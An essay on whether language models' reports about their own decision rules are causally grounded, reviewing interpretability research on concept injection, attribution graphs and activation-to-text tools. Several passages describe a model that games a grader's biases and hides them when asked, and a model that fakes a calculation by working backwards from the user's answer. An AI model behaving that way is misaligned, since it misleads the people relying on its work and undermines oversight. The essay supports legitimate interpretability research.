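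Singh and colleagues add that beating an outsider isn't enough for introspection in the strong sense. A model uses its activations to classify a film review as positive, but nobody would call that introspection. They reserve the word for a second process that monitors the first, and think researchers would need evidence from inside the network to show that one exists. The hospital manager might not need that second process. If the model named the causes of its choices more accurately than any fair outsider, and its reports changed when its decision rule did, those reports would be useful however it produced them.

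## Whether the report is caused by the rule it describes

Comparing a model with outsiders can't show whether its report would change if its decision rule did. Suppose the hospital's model reports that it gives a lot of weight to experience, and its choices confirm this. The report might be a lucky guess, or it might repeat common ideas about hiring from the model's training data, much as observers in the job-applicant experiment correctly said that a good academic record makes someone seem intelligent. Or the developers might have trained the model to give this report, separately from the training that shaped its choices. In all three cases the report is accurate, but it would stay the same if someone changed how the model chose.

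In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan try to exclude such cases from their definition of introspection by requiring a causal link between the internal state and the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. They accept that parts of the description could loosely match what happened. For example, the rhymes in the first lines did influence the later ones. But they think Gemini was most likely imitating what human writers say about their work, so they don't count the description as introspection.

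The definition puts few limits on how the state causes the report. A model may apply a theory of mind to itself as it would to anyone else, so Comsa and Shanahan count it as introspection when a model infers its temperature from its own text. By the same standard, a shopper would be introspecting if she noticed that she kept picking the right-most stockings and concluded that she favoured that side. Nisbett and Wilson would hardly have counted this as direct access.

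### One intervention, two effects

Suppose the hospital tests for a causal link by fine-tuning its model on decisions in which the less experienced nurse got the interview. The revealed weight on experience falls from 60 to −60. In a fresh context window, the reported weight falls from 50 to −50. The report changed along with the rule, so it appears to be grounded in the rule.

However, fine-tuning adjusts many network weights, so it could have made two separate changes. One might make the network favour applications that list fewer years of experience. The other might make it more likely to describe itself as preferring beginners, perhaps because managers in the training text who hire beginners often say they like to. If a researcher could undo only the first change, the revealed weight would return to 60. If the model still reported −50, its report did not depend on the preference.

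This would be a case of causal bypassing. Fine-tuning the model again might not expose the problem, since the new training could make both kinds of change again. Hints in a prompt raise the same difficulty, because a hint may lead a model to change its answer and also to mention the hint, without the change in the answer having caused the mention.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* shows that bypassing happens in practice. The researchers fine-tuned small models to report the activation of a single neuron, one of a network's basic computing units, at a particular word in a text. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports correlated strongly with the true activations on new text. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value while the model ran, without changing the text. A grounded report would have followed the new value. Some reports did, mainly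 for neurons in early layers and words close to the question. For neurons in late layers, at words before the last one, the reports followed the new value no better than chance. The models had apparently learned to estimate the activation from other signals, such as the surrounding text.

Most of the bypassing disappeared when the researchers also overwrote the value during training and taught the models to report the new one. The reports also became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, which supports Morris and Plunkett's expectation that grounded reports generalize better to new situations. But models trained to report some neurons could not report others. This test is also harder to run on a hiring preference, because a researcher would first have to find where the network stores it.

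### A model that could choose before it could report

Atkinson and colleagues looked for grounding by comparing models that made similar choices but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. They first repeated the experiment with fictional characters and randomly drawn weights on the open model Qwen3-32B. They kept the model's own network weights fixed and trained an adapter on the choices of 100 characters, with no reports in the training examples.

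At an early checkpoint (a copy of the adapter saved partway through training), the revealed weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but the reported weights correlated with the revealed ones at only about 0.25. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had therefore learned to follow the rules long before it could state them.

This delay shows that good choices don't automatically come with good reports, but not that the later reports came from the rule, because the extra training could have taught the model to state its preferences by a separate route. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before answering, its reports were comparatively accurate throughout training, although they ran this check only once. The early checkpoint may have had usable information about its preferences that it could not put into numbers without intermediate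 steps. Google's Gemma-4 models showed no delay, since the accuracy of their reports either rose as their choices improved or stayed low.

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, each working on the output of the one before. To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers removed the adapter from more and more layers and watched when the preferences disappeared. In the later checkpoint, the preferences disappeared five or six layers earlier in the network. The researchers suggest that the network already had mechanisms for putting preferences into words, but that these could use a preference only if it was stored in an early enough layer.

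They tested this idea on Qwen3-14B, which had learned to choose well but reported its preferences poorly. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers and froze the rest, its reports became much more accurate. To check whether this was just the effect of training fewer parameters, they repeated the experiment with only later layers trainable. The reports were then uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the choices. This is better evidence about causes than the comparison of checkpoints, because the researchers controlled which layers could learn the preferences.

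### Comparing the parts used for choosing and reporting

If the same stored preference causes both the choices and the reports, the model should rely on many of the same parts for both. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained pairs of much smaller adapters, one on top of the early checkpoint and the other on top of the late one. Both adapters in a pair learned from the same data on a single new character's choices. The researchers kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the late checkpoint reported accurately.

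They then used attribution patching, a method for estimating how much each part of a network contributes to an answer. Switching off each part in turn would measure this directly, but it would take a separate run for every part. Attribution patching estimates all the contributions together:

1. Run the model with the small adapter fully on and record the probabilities of its possible answers.
2. Turn the adapter down to a fraction of its strength and measure how far the probabilities move from the recorded ones.
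3. Calculate how a slight change in each part's output would affect that distance, and multiply the result by the part's output at full strength.
4. Repeat this at several strengths between off and on, and average the results.

For part $j$, the score is

$$a_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_{j,k}\,g_{j,k}$$

where $K$ is the number of strengths (seven in the main experiment), $\delta_{j,k}$ is the part's output before the researchers turn it down, and $g_{j,k}$ is the rate at which the distance changes with that part's contribution. Parts that bring the answer closer to the recorded one get negative scores, so the most negative scores mark the most important parts.

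The researchers calculated one list of scores for choosing and another for reporting. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two are proportional and 0 when they have no overlap:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}$$

Suppose an adapter has three parts, with scores of −3, −1 and 0 for choosing. If the scores for reporting are −3, 0 and −1, the similarity is 9/10, or 0.9. If the reporting scores are 0, −1 and −3, the similarity is only 0.1, because reporting relies mostly on a part that choosing doesn't use.

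The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate adapters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. Layer 38 mattered most for reporting in both groups, and also for choosing in the accurate adapters. In the inaccurate adapters, layer 49 mattered most for choosing, which fits the idea that their preferences were stored too late in the network to affect the reports.

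Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers also tried cross-task patching. They switched on only the groups of network weights that mattered most for choosing, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on reporting came back. They also switched on only the groups that mattered most for reporting, and measured the effect on choosing. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer groups to recover the same share of the effect. Even randomly selected groups recovered more in the accurate adapters, as one would expect if the two tasks shared more of the adapter.

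These results are good evidence that the accurate reports and the choices shared a cause. But that cause may have been a stored fact about the character rather than the process of making any particular choice.

### How far the comparison reaches

All the accurate adapters were built on the late checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on the early checkpoint, so the accurate adapters' higher similarity could partly reflect some other effect of the longer training. Atkinson and colleagues therefore also compared the 100 original characters within the early checkpoint, which reported some characters' preferences much more accurately than others'. Similarity tended to rise with accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.197, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.375. This is weak support for using the similarity score to judge particular reports.

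The score also can't reliably classify a single adapter. The standard deviations were 0.26 for the accurate group and 0.10 for the inaccurate one, so the two ranges overlapped. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen inaccurate adapter would score higher than a randomly chosen accurate one about one time in six.

All the characters had linear rules over five attributes, and the researchers studied small adapters rather than changes to a whole network. A rule that a model learned in ordinary training might be spread over many more parts, or combine several shortcuts. Still, the method doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so researchers could in principle apply it where they have no independent way to check what a model says about itself.

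### Reporting an injected concept

Researchers can also create an internal state in a model and ask the model to report it, as Lindsey did when he injected concepts into Claude models' activations. To get the activation pattern for bread, for example, he recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for similar requests about other words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one.

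An injected concept is a temporary state, so reporting it differs from reporting a decision rule. But detection is fairly good evidence against causal bypassing. Morris and Plunkett point out that a pattern representing bread has nothing to do with the idea of being injected, so it shouldn't directly cause a model to say that it has been. They later added a note acknowledging that detection might not avoid the problem either. Naming the concept is weaker evidence, because the pattern makes a model more likely to talk about bread whether or not the model has detected anything.

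Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it did something. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. But when he injected the matching concept into its activations before that word, it accepted the word as intentional. In the choice blindness experiments, people defended choices they had not made. Claude's claim was also false, since it had not written the word, but it was at least partly grounded because it depended on the model's earlier activations.

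Outside researchers can't alter Claude's activations, so they have used open models for later experiments. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of the injections and Llama 31.7%, counting only coherent responses. Neither gave a false alarm in the control trials. But they named the right concept in at most 14% of responses at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words with little relation to the injected concept.

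Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account because the models seem to detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. The comparison fits the invented answers better than the detection. Nisbett and Wilson thought people knew the content of their thoughts fairly well but were mistaken about their causes, whereas these models often got the content wrong.

### Detection or uncertainty

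*Introspection or entropy?*, an online essay, argues that an injection may simply make a model less sure of its answers. A model that would normally deny having an injected thought would then say "yes" more often. Lindsey had checked that injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to unrelated questions, but the essay objects that counting answers can miss a shift in the underlying scores. If $g$ is the network's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", then, leaving other answers aside,

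$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Suppose an injection raises $g$ by 4. If $g$ starts at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from about 0.005% to 0.25%, an increase that few experiments would detect. If $g$ starts at −2, the probability rises from 12% to 88%.

The essay compares these scores in 14 open models. On average, injections shifted the scores about as much for questions such as whether the Earth is flat as for the question about injected thoughts. The injections also pushed many confident "yes" answers towards "no", as one would expect if they increased uncertainty. When the question named a concept, such as oceans, the models were no more likely to say "yes" after an injection of that concept than after an injection of the concept of masquerades.

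This is a serious problem for experiments that rely on yes-or-no answers. But some models shifted much more on the detection question and others much more on the factual ones, so an average near zero doesn't show that none of them detected the injection. The test with oceans and masquerades is also compatible with Lederman and Mahowald's view that models detect a disturbance without knowing its content.

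In a comment on the essay, a researcher who had run a similar experiment objected that the essay's author left the injection active while the models answered, which adds noise and makes the injected word more likely. In the commenter's experiment, the injection affected only an earlier part of the conversation, so a later report had to draw on stored results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that detection in that experiment rose from 0.3% to nearly 40% when the prompt included accurate information about how models might introspect. But Lederman and Mahowald think the stored results could still make a word more likely without the model recognizing it as injected.

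*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also tested whether injections work by pushing a model in a single direction that favours "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that Google's Gemma 3 27B detected fairly often, and injected the difference between their patterns, then the opposite of that difference. For 23.3% of the pairs, both injections led the model to report a thought. A single "yes" direction can't explain this, but greater uncertainty might, since any large disturbance could make the model more uncertain.

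Asking where an injection occurred is a better test, because uncertainty alone wouldn't tell a model which answer is correct. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked three smaller open models which of ten positions in a text had received the injection. The models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing, though the concepts were selected because the models located them well. When the researchers redirected the attention of one or two components in each network to a different position, that position became the models' most common answer, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. The models' reports therefore depended causally on information inside the network about where the injection occurred.

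Such information may be unusually easy to report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences as the open model OLMo 3 32B processed them. In the best setting, the model named the right sentence 89.6% of the time, while a simple classifier trained on its activations reached 99.1%. A similar classifier reached 37.2% before the network had been trained, compared with 11% for guessing, so a disturbance leaves a trace that spreads through the network even without learning. A preference for nurses with less experience may not leave a trace that is as easy to read.

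A model's report may not reflect even an easily readable trace in its activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models with up to 15 billion weights, and none reported better than chance whether someone had altered its computation. Yet in the two models with calibrated interventions, classifiers detected the alterations from the activations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but stated lower confidence in it after an alteration. Zou and colleagues' results may differ partly because they chose layers, strengths and concepts that their models located well.

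### Correct confabulators

A correct confabulator describes its decision rule accurately, but the rule doesn't cause the description. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some of their accurate adapters with low similarity scores may have been correct confabulators, although the scores could also have missed a real connection. Some participants who judged intelligence in the job-applicant experiment may have been too, since observers who didn't see the file did just as well.

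The hospital could rely on a correct confabulator for years without noticing, because its reports would match its decisions whenever anyone checked. If someone then changed the system's decision rule, its good record would make the manager more likely to believe a report that still described the old rule.

| Test | How a correct confabulator would do |
|---|---|
| Compare its reports with its choices | It passes |
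| Fine-tune it on a new rule and ask again | It passes if the training changes the report separately |
| Change only the stored preference | It fails, because its report stays the same |
| Compare the parts used for choosing and reporting | It should score low, but a grounded model might too |
| Inject a concept and ask whether it detects one | It could pass, because the test doesn't involve its decision rule |

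Changing only the stored preference would be the clearest test, but it requires finding the preference first. A researcher could use attribution patching to find the parts that make the hospital's model favour experience, switch them off, and ask the model to report its weights in a fresh context window. If it still reported a strong preference for experience, that part of the report was probably not grounded. If the reported weight fell, the researcher would need to check the reported weights on qualifications and notice period. If those fell too, switching off the parts might have damaged the model's ability to answer.

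## What inspecting the internals adds and where it falls short

In their study of how people judged a job applicant, Nisbett and Bellows could observe only what participants chose and said. They could not remove a preference from one participant and ask her again, so they had to infer the true causes from differences between groups. A researcher with full access to a language model can record every activation behind a single answer, alter any of them and rerun the computation. In principle, the researcher can then check a self-report against the computation it describes.

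Rerunning a model with one feature of the prompt changed shows whether that feature affects its answer, but not how the model combines the features. A child who adds 36 and 59 in columns and a child who counts up from 59 both get 95, and both get 96 if the 36 becomes a 37. To learn which method a child or a model used, someone has to look at the intermediate steps.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

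Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each typically has several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates part of the original network using 30 million "features". Many features represent something a person can name, such as Texas. Where the replacement failed to match the original on a prompt, they added a correction they could not interpret.

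The researchers then gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and drew an attribution graph, a map of how the active features influenced one another and the answer. To find out what each feature responded to, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99.

The graph showed the model working out the rough size of the answer and its last digit in parallel. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a final 6 and a final 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95, because 95 is 3 away from 92, while the next closest number ending in 5 is 7 away. In this simplified version of the method, the answer is right whenever the rough estimate $r$ is less than 5 from the true sum $s$, since

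$$|r-s|<5 \quad\text{implies}\quad |r-(s\pm 10)|>5$$

and no other number with the right last digit is as close. The model never has to carry a one.

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by altering the original model. When they reversed the features for a final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the same tens digit. Reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6, so the account isn't exact. The feature that combines a 6 and a 9 also helped the model date a journal article by adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

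They also asked Claude for the sum in an ordinary conversation, and then how it had got the answer. It said it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The researchers traced how the model produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the method it described.

### Confabulation or a different level of description

Claude's explanation closely fits Nisbett and Wilson's account. They listed explicit cultural rules as one source of people's causal theories, and carrying the one is a rule children learn at school. Most people would probably give the same explanation if asked how a stranger had added 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add as training adjusts its network to produce right answers.

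The evidence for confabulation is incomplete. The researchers report tracing how Claude produced the number 95, but not how it produced the words about carrying, so they showed that the explanation was inaccurate but not what led Claude to give it. The explanation was also partly right, since the model does use a memorized table to add single digits. And Claude may have taken the question as a request for a method the user could follow. A teacher who sees the answer at a glance might also explain it using column addition, although saying "I added" would be misleading.

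One could also object that both accounts are true at different levels. A pocket calculator switches transistors, and it also adds. Perhaps "carrying the one" similarly describes what the two paths accomplish together.

A higher-level description still has consequences that researchers can test. If the model carried a one, its estimate of the total should depend on the sum of the last digits. Someone who adds in columns and loses the ones column knows only that the answer is between 80 and 98. When the Anthropic team suppressed the features that combine the 6 and the 9, the model's answers spread over only about five numbers. The model still had a good estimate of the total, and it had not reached that estimate by carrying.

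Errors provide another test of whether a model uses the schoolbook method. Models write the leftmost digit of an answer first, so they must anticipate whether a carry will reach it. In 147 + 256, the tens digits add up to only 9, so they produce a carry only because the ones digits do. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that the models they tested looked just one digit ahead and failed when one carry depended on another like this. The schoolbook method handles such carries correctly. The results show how a model can get most sums right without following the method people would use to explain them, though Claude was not among the models tested.

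In other cases, different descriptions can be compatible. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm. On a dial numbered from 0 to 9, for example, moving nine places forward from 6 lands on 5. The algorithm could be another way to describe how a model finds the last digit, and it doesn't conflict with the account of Claude's two paths the way carrying does.

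The hospital's model can therefore explain its choice of Rosa correctly without mentioning features or layers. If its explanation is that it chose her for her experience, suppressing its representation of her experience should make it less likely to choose her. The explanation is wrong if the results of such tests differ from what it implies.

### Explanations that look equally good

Inspection can also support an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues told Claude about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances, and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active before Claude answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude's most likely answer became decreased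 appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder problems, which it had also represented as a possible diagnosis.

The stated reason was therefore a real cause of the answer. An outside observer with medical training could have named it too, so by Nisbett and Wilson's criterion, Claude's explanation would not have counted as evidence of awareness. The internals show that the reason was accurate, regardless of whether an observer could have guessed it. But Claude could still have confabulated a correct explanation, because the researchers didn't test whether the same features caused the explanation.

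In another experiment, a user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and claimed to have got 4 by hand. Claude can't work out that cosine directly, but its written reasoning gave the value as 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The attribution graph showed that Claude had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4" or for dividing by 5, Claude became less likely to write 0.8. When the problem called for the square root of 0.64 instead, the graph showed Claude computing the root of 64.

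A reader could easily take both passages for ordinary working. Changing the user's answer would also have exposed the problem, since Claude's reasoning always ended at whatever answer the user suggested. The graph also shows how the suggestion entered the calculation. However, the researchers already suspected what they would find, while an auditor who reads thousands of explanations usually has no such suspicion to start from.

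### Why a full record is not enough

A complete record of the hospital model's activations would contain everything that happened when it chose Rosa, but it would be an enormous list of numbers, and someone would still have to work out which ones mattered and what they represented. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

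The missing parts may include the kind of influence that people overlook. Attribution graphs take as given which parts of a text the network attends to, and don't explain why. Suppose the hospital's model favours whichever applicant comes first because it attends more to the first application. A graph might correctly show that Rosa's experience contributed to the choice, but not that it counted for more because her application came first. A manager who saw the graph might then believe the model's explanation more firmly.

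Researchers also have to decide what each feature means, usually by choosing a label that fits the texts that activate it. Their own causal theories can affect that choice. A feature that seems to represent "experience" might respond to long applications instead. Lindsey and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their labels before they measured the effects of altering the features.

Even a well-understood feature may account for only some of a model's decisions. The researchers studied a model that had learned to exploit the known biases of an automated grader, for example by adding a verse about the task to a poem or putting chocolate in recipes. Features representing these biases were active in all 100 test conversations. Suppressing them lowered the probability of starting the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. But when the model recommended chocolate for soup, most of the influence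 came through other paths. Training had apparently also given it a direct habit of suggesting chocolate. If the model said it was trying to please the grader, that would explain the verse well but leave out most of what led it to recommend chocolate for the soup.

Researchers also need to test internal measures on cases where they already know the answer. Atkinson and colleagues measured the accuracy of all 32 pairs of adapters before comparing similarity scores, but nobody has equivalent measurements for the hospital's model.

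Some researchers are more optimistic about reading networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, and that the apparent tangles that led researchers to build replacement models came mostly from fixable problems. In the last layer of one older image model, ordinary design improvements raised the share of easily interpreted neurons from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could avoid the errors that replacement models introduce, but they would still need to work out how many individually clear neurons combined to favour Rosa.

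### Turning activations into sentences

Tracing a decision by hand takes a great deal of work, so researchers have trained models to describe activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two modified copies of the model under study:

1. They record the model's activation at one point in a text, from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
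2. They insert it into the first copy, the verbalizer, in a place where a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes a short description.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring the reconstruction closer to the original.

If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the score is

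$$1-\frac{\text{average of } \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. For three Claude models, the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the text to be readable English or a true explanation. The researchers therefore trained the verbalizer on summaries that Claude had written of the text before each activation, then penalized it for drifting from that style. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement, describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". The researchers are more careful in the research paper, where they note that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

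The descriptions have nevertheless led to discoveries. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English-speaking users in another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating such a user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated that the user was. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

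The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. When Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description included a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version, and used the difference between the two to alter Claude's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

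*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a conceptual paper from October 2026, argues that a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description explains anything. Its example is a description stating that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from those words alone, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the reconstruction score.

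Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results support this. They removed individual claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did the most damage, but removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated ones. If reconstruction quality measured only truth, removing either kind of false claim should have the same effect. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. The test covered only claims about the text, which researchers can easily check, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

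The argument shows that a high score can't establish why a model acted, but not that the descriptions are usually wrong about it.

### Applying the observer test to the tools

A natural language autoencoder may produce plausible explanations for the same reasons as the model it describes. The verbalizer is a copy of that model, so it has probably learned the same causal theories. Suppose the verbalizer describes the hospital model's activation as "weighing Rosa's experience in intensive care". It might have decoded this from the activation, or it might have recovered only the general content of the applications and added the reason anyone would expect.

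A version of Nisbett and Wilson's criterion could help distinguish these cases. A researcher could give another model only the text of the applications and ask it to describe what the hospital's model is probably computing. The researcher would then alter the activation and see whether this description or the verbalizer's better predicted how the choice changed. If the text-only description did just as well, there would be no evidence that the verbalizer had read more than the topic from the activation.

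The Russian case would probably pass such a test, because a reader of the English prompt would have no reason to mention Russian. Some broader evidence also suggests that the tool adds information. In an automated benchmark, AI investigators had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those using natural language autoencoders did better than those using the comparison methods. But the researchers knew the right answer in advance. The October 2026 paper points out that auditors most want help with hidden objectives in ordinary models, where there is no known answer to check against.

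That paper recommends reporting which activation a description identifies separately from what the activation is said to do. Researchers should then test a sample of the claims about what activations do by altering those activations, with stricter tests where mistakes would be more serious. The hospital would treat "weighing Rosa's experience" as a hypothesis until someone had suppressed the activation it describes and seen Rosa's chances fall.

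Other tools provide less of an explanation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that lists words for the concepts represented at a given layer. It gives less weight to groups of activations that produce poor readings, and filters out spurious words. A list such as "experience, night shifts, first" can't include a false account of how these concepts affected the choice. But a reader who wants an explanation has to supply one, and may choose whichever concept seems most plausible.

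### Whether self-reports are still needed

Inspection might make self-reports unnecessary, since it lets researchers examine a model's computation directly. Claude's account of how it does addition didn't reveal the two paths it uses. The case for inspection is even stronger when a model has learned to withhold information. Training had penalized the grader-pleasing model for mentioning the grader's biases, so it kept them secret when asked, but researchers could still find the features that represented them.

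Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He gives this as one reason to develop monitors that read activations directly.

However, the same December 2026 update shows that inspection is far from replacing other methods. Anthropic's interpretability team had aimed for years to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but this has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey considers translating activations into text useful enough to support Anthropic's existing monitors, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar shift away from ambitious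 reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

For now, it makes more sense to use self-reports and inspection to check each other. A self-report is easy to get and can suggest where to look. If the hospital's model mentions Rosa's notice period, a researcher can search for a representation of it and suppress it to see whether the choice changes. Inspection can in turn suggest better questions to ask the model, such as whether it noticed the order of the applications. When the two disagree, a well-controlled intervention should usually count for more than the self-report, because it shows what changes the choice.

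Agreement between a self-report and a verbalizer's description is reassuring only if the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose that each wrongly credits experience in 30% of cases. Both will be wrong in 9% of cases if their errors are independent, but could be wrong together in as many as 30% if they rely on the same beliefs about hiring. Treating their agreement as confirmation would be the mistake that Nisbett and Wilson warned about when participants and observers gave the same answers.

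Inspecting a model's internals replaces much of the indirect method Nisbett and Wilson used in 1977. Researchers no longer have to judge a model's access to its own decision process only by whether its reports are more accurate than an observer's guesses, because they can look for a causal path from the decision to the report. But inspection doesn't change how a model produces an explanation when no such path exists. Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people rely on general theories about what causes behavior is still a good account of answers like Claude's claim that it added two numbers by carrying the one.

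Most people who rely on these explanations can't inspect the model's internals. If the hospital uses its model through a company's online service, the manager has no access to the model's activations. She can only rerun the model on altered applications and compare its explanations with outsiders' guesses, much as Nisbett and Wilson did with people.
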